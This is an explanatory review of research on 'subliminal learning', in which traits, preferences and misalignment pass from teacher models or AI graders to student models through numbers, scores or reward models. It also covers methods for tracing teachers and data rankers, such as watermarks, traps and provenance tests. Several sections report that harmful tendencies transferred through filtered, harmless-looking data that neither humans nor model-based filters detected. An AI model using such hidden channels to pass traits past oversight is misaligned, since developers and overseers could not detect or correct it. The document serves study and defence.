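1. Give a copy of a model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue number sequences, such as "285, 574, 384".
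3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
5. Ask the student about its favorite animal in many different ways.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes a study published in Nature in April 2026. Student models trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher with a favorite animal or tree named that favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

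Misalignment, a tendency to give harmful answers, also passed from teacher to student, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on it still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers didn't.

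To check whether their filter had missed something, the researchers also read many examples themselves and asked language models to find the trait in the data. Neither method found the trait reliably, so a filter that looks for suspicious content offers little protection.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A model uses many of the same weights to choose numbers and to name animals. Changing the weights to favor owls can therefore slightly change which numbers the model picks, though the differences are rare. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier research that traced most of the effect to a few "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Ignoring those positions during training removed most of the transfer.

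Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. A simplified version goes like this. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. For a given input, let J describe how much the output changes when each weight changes, so the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

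step = η·JᵀJΔ

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves toward the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

Δ·step = η·|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. For example, suppose training the teacher to love owls raised one of its weights by 0.1 and another by 0.2, and the model's next number depends on their sum, which is now 0.3 higher in the teacher. A student that learns to match that sum might raise both weights by 0.15. This brings it closer to the teacher's weights, and so to the teacher's liking for owls, although it was trained only on numbers.

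A student with different starting weights might match the numbers by changing weights that have nothing to do with owls. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a favorite animal to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

### When traits cross between different models

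The theorem guarantees that training pushes the student toward the teacher when both models start from the same weights. It doesn't rule out transfer between models that start from different weights, and later studies have found such transfer.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports statistically significant transfer of tree and color preferences through number sequences between small open models with different starting weights and designs.

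One explanation for the weaker effect involves steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that push it toward a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that steering a model toward a trait helps it predict text from a teacher with that trait. This improvement was most reliable when the text and the direction came from the same model. A student from another family therefore gains less by moving toward the trait.

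A teacher model's traits seem to pass to a different model more easily through ordinary language than through number sequences. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this transfer is possible when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects. The meaning of those answers may contain faint clues to the traits, so this could partly be a different effect from the one in the number sequences.

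Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether political and social opinions pass from teacher models to student models. They trained Llama models on answers to US opinion surveys, using questions on which the majority answers of two groups differed. This produced pairs of teachers with opposite leanings on party, education or religion. They then had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary tests, including MMLU and the math test GSM8K, and trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers.

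"Values" here means agreement with a group's majority answers:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

If a student picks the first group's answer on 120 questions and the second's on 80, its agreement with the first group is 0.6. When the researchers compared the students of opposite teachers, the students leaned toward their own teacher's group in every combination of trait, test and student model. The effect was weakest in Qwen. The GSM8K result is the most striking because grade-school math problems involve little opinion.

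This seems to conflict with Cloud and colleagues' failed transfers. Part of the reason may be that comparing two students whose teachers have opposite views can reveal smaller shifts than counting how often one student says "owl". Full answers to test questions may also carry more of a teacher's habits than random-looking numbers do.

### AI feedback as a source of labels

In AI feedback, the earlier model may grade the text that the student learns from without writing any of it. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes an early large dataset of this kind, UltraFeedback. Its builders collected about 64,000 instructions and, for each one, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer it. GPT-4 then scored the roughly 256,000 answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following.

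The original paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), reports that a reward model trained only on these scores beat earlier open reward models by more than 6.3% on average at predicting human preferences. But the dataset recorded GPT-4's preferences, and the target label was what people would prefer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer one answer over another and the probability that the AI grader does. If 60% of people would choose answer A over answer B, and the AI grader chooses A 90% of the time, the labels are biased toward A.

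Developers now often combine many graders. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies among its labelers, some of them with web search. Combining graders reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but not of quirks the models share.

The choice of grader matters because models judge answers differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four models compared favored longer answers. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a model trained on another model's judgments can also learn to rate that model's answers too highly. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the labeler for a smaller Llama model. It compared how often the smaller model's answers beat those of other models, but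 not what opinions the answers expressed.

### Do the labels change a model's opinions?

Bhatia and colleagues further trained the models they had already trained on written examples, using UltraFeedback and three methods. PPO first trains a reward model and then uses its scores. DPO and SimPO learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of supportive answers.

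| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The researchers call these changes minimal, which seems to understate the change in answers about climate change. DPO also raised the share of opposing answers by 10 points on both immigration and climate change. But nobody trained the same models on another grader's labels for the same answers, so it's unclear whether GPT-4's preferences in particular caused these shifts.

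The better and worse answers in UltraFeedback mostly differ in style, such as length and tone, and rarely in stance. To see what happens when the stances differ, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they labeled the supportive answers as better, training with DPO raised a Llama model's share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 percentage points. SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO didn't change it, probably because PPO penalizes a model for moving far from where it started.

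*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) found a similar effect. Copies of the same model diverged when one learned from feedback mostly from Democrats and the other from feedback mostly from Republicans. In both studies, the researchers chose the labels to create a strong contrast, so the results show what preference labels can do but don't establish what a typical AI grader does.

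Grades may also preserve opinions a model has already learned from written examples. Liu and colleagues gave Llama models a strong party leaning and then trained them on balanced answers. Training the models to imitate these answers removed the leaning, but using the answers as preference pairs with DPO left most of it in place.

### Traits that pass through scores alone

Grades, like numbers, can carry a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write five number sequences for each prompt. They used a second copy of Qwen to calculate how much more probable each sequence became when that copy was told to love cats. They labeled the sequence with the largest increase "better" and the one with the smallest "worse". After DPO training on these pairs, the student model's preference for cats rose relative to a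 control, and it fell when the researchers swapped the labels. The effect was weaker for pandas.

Subtracting a neutral copy's score isolates the hidden signal, but ordinary training doesn't include that step. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the grader's full score. The hidden preference made up only 0.4–4% of the grader's total effect. The grader was a copy of the student's own model with a favorite animal. Students wrote lists of numbers or invented words, eight attempts at a time, and learned from how each attempt's score compared with the others. For each student, the researchers trained a matching student whose grader had a different favorite animal.

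The experiment had 48 versions, two of which were excluded for technical reasons. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student clearly shifted toward its grader's animal. Graders preferred invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or numbers of a certain size, which helps explain the signal. In the other versions, some transfer probably occurred but was too small to detect.

The shifts were tiny. Typically, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the twins. The animals that students named in their answers changed in only two versions. When the grader was larger or came from a different model family, no version showed clear transfer.

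Kim and Choi also used graders that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only numbers or invented words. In seven of 12 versions, the student's preferred manner shifted, and in four of those the shift also appeared in its answers. But in two of the seven, the student had shifted away from the grader's preference by the end of training. In both of these studies, a grader's score was the probability it gave to a text. Many graders in practice write a rating or a verdict instead, and it is less clear how much of a hidden trait would pass through those.

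### Reward models that start from different models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the original language model remains in a reward model after training on preferences. They used ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, to score one-word answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

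"Values" here means how highly a reward model ranks certain words. The researchers used psychologists' lists of words about agency (achieving one's own goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships with others, such as "love" and "family"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The order reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

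The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed bell curves, one group's average would be higher than about 66% of the other group. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

One developer trained reward models on Gemma and Llama using the same preference data, and the Gemma version gave its top score to "Love" while the Llama version gave its top score to "Freedom", so different preference data can't be the whole explanation. Size could also have contributed, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The researchers addressed this by comparing the original language models directly.

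### The implicit reward

Their comparison relies on a formula from reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a model starts with the probability π_old(y) for answer y, and training rewards that answer with r(y) while penalizing large changes, the best possible new model is:

π_new(y) = π_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

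r(y) = β · log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) + a constant

The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if neither came from the other. If Gemma is the old model and Llama is the new one, r(y) is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Researchers call this an implicit reward.

Very rare words can distort the log ratio. In the made-up example below, a junk word has the largest log ratio, although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

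| Word | Gemma | Llama | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 2% | 40% | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Love | 60% | 15% | −1.4 | −0.52 |
| A junk word | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 6.9 | Almost 0 |

On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size. The small Llama and Gemma models showed the agency and communion pattern before they were trained to follow instructions, so the difference goes back to their original training on large amounts of text.

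### How much preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the Gemma version raised its scores for agency words like "choice", and the Llama version raised its scores for communion words like "families". The gap between the two models' scores narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stayed about constant and never closed.

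The researchers varied the size of another dataset from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to largely close it. The source of the data made little difference.

That number doesn't apply to every model. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion even more than the one built on Gemma did, and it still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000. That team's method preserves the original model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the model's preferences. Since the gap between the original models grows with model size, larger reward models might need more data, though the researchers didn't test this.

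### From favorite words and animals to behavior

These measures may not predict what a model does for its users. For example, a student that says "owl" more often may not have learned to like owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the teachers in such studies love the animal, so the student may only have learned to think of it more often. Kim and Choi found some support for this. When they told graders to hate an animal instead of love it, the graders mostly kept the same preference for larger or smaller numbers.

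The misaligned students are a partial answer, because that test measured harmful replies rather than a favorite word. *Beyond Owls* (2026) also found that a student could learn a skill from unrelated data. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, and a stronger tendency to bring up letters would hardly explain that gain.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and learning a small set of additions to them. In their experiments with open models, the effect depended on how many additions LoRA could make, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training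 mentioned them in 50% afterwards when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 13% when there was no system prompt.

If that holds generally, many inherited traits would disappear in a product with different instructions. But Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, and they found the same kind of transfer in a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the objection applies to the GPT-4.1 results.

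Survey answers are closer to real opinions, but they don't predict everything either. When Liu and colleagues gave their models the survey opinions, the models' scores on three standard tests of social bias didn't consistently change with them. Bhatia and colleagues used free-form answers, which are even closer to what users see. They relied on GPT-4o to judge the stance of those answers, though two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%.

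The main objection to the reward model results is that people rarely want one-word answers. Christian and colleagues reply that their results held across 54 wordings of the questions, and that earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. But they didn't use the reward models to train chatbots, so we don't know whether a chatbot trained with the Llama-based reward model would be more likely to advise someone to take a job abroad, and one trained with the Gemma-based model more likely to advise them to stay near family.

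## How can the system that chose the labels be traced?

In late 2010 Google ran a test that traced its own rankings into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Danny Sullivan described it in Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* (2011). Google's engineers had become suspicious in May 2010 because of Bing's results for misspelled searches. When someone typed "torsoraphy", Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed a Wikipedia page about it first. Bing didn't correct the spelling but put the same page on top. In October, Google also noticed that Bing's top ten results overlapped with its own much more than before.

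Google then wrote code to put unrelated pages at the top of its results for about 100 made-up queries, such as "hiybbprqag". Before the test, these queries returned nothing or a few poor matches on either Google or Bing. Starting on December 17, about 20 Google engineers ran the queries at home in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar switched on, and clicked on the top results. By December 31, some of the planted pages had appeared on Bing for the same queries. Bing showed the planted page for between seven and nine of the roughly 100 queries, depending on when Google checked.

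Microsoft told eWeek that click data from people who had opted in to programs like the toolbar was one of many signals in Bing's ranking (*Microsoft's Bing is Copying Google Web-Search Results*, 2011). Stefan Weitz, the director of Bing, dismissed the test as a "hack to confuse and manipulate" some of those signals.

Microsoft's defenders argued that people are free to tell any search engine which result they prefer, and that Bing was learning from these choices instead of copying Google's list. This is a reasonable defense of using clicks in general, but each click also carried information about Google's ranking. For the made-up queries, the clicks carried no other information, because Google had instructed its engineers to click on the top result.

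### Why planted results are strong evidence

When two search engines agree on an ordinary query, they may have found the same good page independently. Google ruled this out by planting pages in its own results and then checking whether Bing showed them too. Even if Bing had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each planted page by itself, the chance of seven or more matches in 100 would be about 1 in 70 billion.

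Google said it didn't know why most of the queries failed. Search Engine Land suggested that Bing relied on Google's ranking mainly when it had few other signals. All the nonsense queries lacked other signals, so that would explain why some worked but not why more than 90 failed. Bing may have ignored results with too few clicks, but Microsoft didn't publish its rules.

With such a low success rate, a small test could easily miss real copying. If each marker has an 8% chance of getting through, a tester who plants ten will see no matches 43% of the time. The test also can't show how much Google's ranking affected Bing's results for ordinary queries.

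Google could plant markers in a ranking because it owned the ranking system. People who suspect an AI developer has used their writing can usually plant markers only in the documents themselves.

### Traps hidden in text

Suppose the beekeeping club generates 1,000 random strings, hides one on its website and keeps the other 999 private. It measures the probability a language model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the website, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving the highest probability. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes an earlier test of this type that used random sequences or swapped Unicode characters. It proposes using watermarked rephrasings of the owner's text instead.

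In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) put made-up sequences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They could detect long sequences repeated many times, but with an AUC of only 0.75, so a single trap is weak evidence.

Standard deduplication would delete most copies of a repeated trap, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies "fuzzy" traps, which are near-copies of one another. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts that can be worded in many ways, and finds that they survive data filtering better than earlier markers.

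Detecting a trap shows that the model trained on the planted text, but not how the text got into the dataset. A link, a Reddit post or a quality classifier could each have contributed to its inclusion. If the trap isn't detected, the model may still have trained on the page without memorizing the trap. A trap made of a random string could also lower the page's quality score and keep the page out of the dataset.

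A publisher could adapt this method to test a ranker. It could write each of 500 pages in two styles, one chatty and one like an encyclopedia, publish one version of each page at random, and hide a different trap in every published page. If it then detected more traps from the encyclopedia-style pages in the model, some system between publication and training had probably favored that style. The test would need many pages because most traps are hard to detect.

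### Watermarks that survive training

AI companies can watermark everything their models write. In one common method, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of next tokens, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of this preference, and they call such text "radioactive".

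To look for the trace, the teacher's owner can feed watermarked text to the suspect model and check whether its top prediction for each next token is green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains the statistics. Suppose the green list always contains a quarter of the vocabulary. If the model has never trained on the watermarked text, the number of green tokens among N predictions follows a binomial distribution with:

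mean = 0.25·N

standard deviation = √(N × 0.25 × 0.75)

For 100,000 predictions, the mean number of green tokens is 25,000 and the standard deviation is about 137. A count of 25,700 is only 25.7% of the predictions, but it would be about five standard deviations above the mean. The test has to skip repeated phrases, because a model may choose a green token just by copying the passage it was given.

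Sander and colleagues used a Llama 2 model to generate 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, then mixed them with unmarked ones to train another Llama model. When 5% of the training data was watermarked, their test for the watermark gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a model trained without watermarked text would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests.

That test needs the suspect model's predictions for text the tester chooses, but many companies reveal only their model's answers. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a better test for this situation:

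1. Collect answers from the suspect model.
2. Have the teacher write answers watermarked with its real key, and others watermarked with many decoy keys that it never used in public.
3. For each set of answers, calculate how the weights of a small separate model would have to change to make those answers more probable.
4. Remove the changes that answers from unwatermarked models also produce.
5. Check whether the suspect's remaining changes resemble those for the real key more than those for the decoys.

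With 999 decoys, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first by luck. At this false-positive rate, the test detected 79% of 1,200 student models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The older method detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Further training on unmarked text can weaken the signal in a student's answers.

The teacher in these experiments used TextSeal, a watermark that Meta introduced in May 2026. It uses secret keys instead of ordinary random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so each token keeps its original probability on average, and it has no green list (Sander, Chang and colleagues, *TextSeal*, 2026).

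Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that other major developers would add their own watermarks. These won't help trace the models behind older datasets such as Alpaca and WildChat. Watermarks are also weaker in code and factual writing, where the model has fewer equally good words to choose from. Even a clear detection doesn't reveal whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited someone else's.

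### A mark hidden in scores

A text watermark can't trace an AI grader that returns only scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the scores instead. The grader rated answers from 0 to 100 and was secretly set to favor one of two acceptable ways of answering, such as two styles of quotation marks or two ways of solving a programming problem. If an answer scored at least 60 on quality, the grader added five points if it used the favored option and subtracted five if it used the other.

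The students wrote all their own training answers and received only the final scores. Students trained with one secret preference chose the preferred option 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained without it, depending on the model and the test. With four preferences at once, the average increase was 8 to 15 points.

Li and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect this by comparing eight marked student models with 100 similar models trained without the secret preferences. All eight matched the hidden pattern more closely than any of the 100 did. None of 40 other models from different families crossed the detection threshold. The mark was still detectable after ordinary further training, but training designed to remove it reduced the effect to 1.8 points in one set-up.

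The experiment is also good evidence that a ranking objective can pass to a student through scores alone. The two groups of students had the same training except for the secret preference, so that preference must have caused the difference. But the detection method only works if the grader's owner planted a preference in advance, so it can't be used to tell whether an existing model learned from GPT-4's ordinary judgments.

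### Identifying a teacher without a watermark

Student models also reproduce patterns that occur naturally in their teachers' text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on text from five teachers. Comparing the wording of students and teachers didn't reliably identify a student's teacher. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better, identifying the right teacher 51–71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

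Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They measured each model's loss on text from every candidate teacher, where a lower loss means better predictions, and calculated:

score = earlier version's loss − student's loss

Suppose there are two candidates:

| Text written by | Earlier version's loss | Student's loss | Score |
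|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Teacher B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The student predicts B's text better than A's, but so did its earlier version, perhaps because B writes in a simple style. The student improved most on A's text, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

This method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves. It also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In one experiment, a student's teacher was already identifiable after 32 training examples.

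It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher. A stricter test detected 13 of the 19 students and six of the seven public models. It missed nearly all the students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning before answering. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, even the simpler method failed on all seven public models. This is a serious limitation because many companies hide their models' reasoning.

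Rawat and colleagues also examined models with unknown teachers. Their results suggest that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released in March 2025, may have been trained on R1's output. They had no suitable earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS for comparison and called their conclusion about it highly uncertain. The candidate teachers may also have been trained on one another's output, so the top candidate could be the actual teacher's own teacher or another student of the actual teacher.

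### Testing whether one model came from another

Other tests check whether a developer built a model by modifying an existing one. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the fact that language models memorize recent training examples better than older ones. If the original developer shuffled its training data, how well another model has memorized those examples should correlate with their order only if that model was built from the original.

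Researchers tested over 40 modified versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower. The tester needs to know the order of the original training data, which most companies keep secret.

Another approach compares the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a suspect model agrees with the original more often than unrelated models do. A shared unusual mistake is better evidence of a connection than a shared correct answer. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) therefore makes the comparison more sensitive by choosing multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do.

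In one example with 40 such questions, a model built from the original gave the same answer as the original to 39, and an unrelated model did so for 10. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. When most pairs are unrelated, even a 1% error rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs were related, the test would correctly flag about 88 pairs and wrongly flag 99.

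These tests could help explain inherited preferences, such as the differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. But they only work on models that answer questions or assign probabilities to text, and many reward models return only scores.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Training-data attribution starts with something a model wrote and looks for the documents that led to it. One approach is to estimate each document's influence, meaning how much the probability of the answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training:

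influence ≈ a · H⁻¹d

Here d is the change in the model's weights that would make the document more probable, and a is the change that would make the answer more probable. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight. If we ignore this adjustment, a document with d = (0.2, 0.1) has an influence of 0.05 on an answer with a = (0.3, −0.1). Because the influence is positive, training more on the document would make the answer more likely. Large models have billions of weights, so researchers can only approximate H.

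A simpler approach is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It searches trillions of tokens in a few seconds. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the same phrase may appear on thousands of pages. Text matching also misses influences that don't involve shared words, as when training on number sequences made a student model favor owls in its answers.

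Both approaches can find only documents that are in the training data. If a ranker removed 400 good pages from one region, neither approach will list those pages as a reason the model lacks information about that region.

### From the documents to the ranker

Suppose OLMoTrace finds the beekeeping club's guide in a model's training data. The guide could be there because Reddit users voted for it, because a crawler gave it high priority, or because a quality classifier scored its style highly. Finding the guide doesn't show which of these happened. Planted text and watermarks have the same problem, since they identify a document or a teacher model but not the system that selected the document.

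The scores of the selected items could provide a clue. If a builder kept everything above a cut-off, scoring the dataset again with the same ranker should reveal a sharp edge. There will be no items just below the cut-off and often many just above it, as in LAION-5B. A different ranker will usually give a smoother pattern. For example, an investigator might score a dataset with two versions of CLIP:

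| Score | Items, using version A | Items, using version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 to 0.27 | 0 | 700 |
| 0.27 to 0.28 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 0.28 to 0.29 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 0.29 to 0.30 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

The sudden jump at 0.28 suggests that the builder used version A. But the investigator needs the exact version of the ranker, and later filtering or a mixture of several cut-offs could make the jump less sudden. This check also doesn't work for search engines whose scores are secret.

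Another option is to run several candidate rankers again and see which one's results overlap most with the dataset. Suppose a pool of 10,000 pages contains all 500 pages in a dataset, and an investigator takes the top 500 pages from search engine A. By chance, the two sets should share:

500 × 500 / 10,000 = 25 pages

The standard deviation is about 5, so an overlap of 180 pages would be far too large to be a coincidence. But search engine B might share 90 pages with the dataset, which is also far more than chance would produce. Search engines tend to rank many of the same pages highly, so an overlap greater than chance isn't enough to identify which engine was used.

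The investigator can separate them by looking at pages that only one engine ranks highly:

| Pages in the top 500 of | Pages in the pool | Of these, in the dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both engines | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Only A | 350 | 105 | 30% |
| Only B | 350 | 15 | 4% |
| Neither | 9,150 | 305 | 3% |

Pages that only B ranks highly are hardly more common in the dataset than pages that neither engine ranks highly. B's overlap with the dataset therefore comes almost entirely from pages that A also ranks highly. This suggests that the source was A or a third ranker that resembles A.

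A real investigation would be harder because today's search results may differ from the ones the builder downloaded, and outsiders often don't know which pages were in the original pool. Google was similarly uncertain in October 2010, when its only evidence was the growing overlap between its results and Bing's. It became confident after it changed its own ranking and saw the changes appear on Bing.

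An investigator who identifies the ranker may still not know its objective. A search engine that maximizes clicks and one that maximizes time spent on a page might return the same top 500 results, so the dataset would fit both objectives equally well. To distinguish the two objectives, the investigator would need information from the ranker's owner or a query for which they produce different results.

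## What do dataset records and disclosure laws reveal about the ranker?

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if dataset builders recorded how they selected their data. The table lists what a record would need to include to identify an upstream ranker and its effect, and compares that list with the datasheet Schuhmann and colleagues published for LAION-5B, the image collection that LAION selected with CLIP.

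| What the record needs | What it makes possible | LAION-5B's datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker's name, version and date | Running the same ranker again | CLIP ViT-B/32 for English, MCLIP (no version given) for other languages; September 2021 to January 2022 |
| The query or prompt | Knowing what the ranker compared items with | Each picture's alt text, included with the pair |
| Each item's score | Trying out stricter cut-offs | Yes |
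| The cut-off | Knowing how selective the ranker was | 0.28 for English, 0.26 for the rest |
| The rejected items, or a sample | Finding good items that the ranker dropped | No |
| The ranking objective | Comparing it with the target label | Names the measure (cosine similarity) but not what OpenAI trained CLIP to do |

This record is good because anyone can see which model selected the English pairs and work out what a higher cut-off would remove. It omits the model's training objective, but that does little harm because OpenAI described CLIP's training in a paper. However, according to the datasheet, OpenAI kept CLIP's training pairs private, so readers can't trace the selection back to the data CLIP learned from.

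The main gap in LAION's records is that it didn't save the image-caption pairs it rejected. Without them, nobody can estimate the probability that a given pair was included. LAION published its code, so someone could try to repeat the selection, but the dataset consists of links, and LAION doesn't guarantee that the images are still online. Keeping every rejected pair would have been expensive, but a random sample of 10,000 would have been enough to estimate the share with accurate captions to within about one percentage point.

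A datasheet is a standard list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and uses. One question is whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether the sample is representative. LAION gave the sizes of both sets but didn't say whether its sample was representative. Another question covers preprocessing, cleaning and labeling, including the removal of items. LAION's answer begins "No preprocessing or labelling is done", although CLIP had removed almost nine in ten pictures. LAION describes the filter in its answers about data collection, but someone who read only the answer about cleaning could easily conclude that no model had filtered the data.

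Croissant, a format for dataset descriptions that software can read, could make records easier to search and compare. But it can only hold what the builder wrote down, and many developers write little. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis which found that only 44.2% of models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, a document that describes a model.

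### When the ranker changes without notice

A ranker's name is of limited use if the owner keeps changing the ranker. Perspective API, a Google service, scores how likely a comment is to seem rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers used its scores to build RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text, picking about 25,000 sentences from each of four score ranges. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored those sentences in February 2023.

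| Toxicity score | Sentences when published (2020) | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | About 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | About 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | About 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

The builders had also split each sentence into a prompt, which a model receives, and a continuation. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%.

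The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for less than six months, had scored 37 language models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' saved answers, the measured share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 changed places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

For one method of reducing toxicity, the average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within a few months of publication, and the researchers found no announcement that would explain the drop. Perspective's maintainers say they can't notify users of every update.

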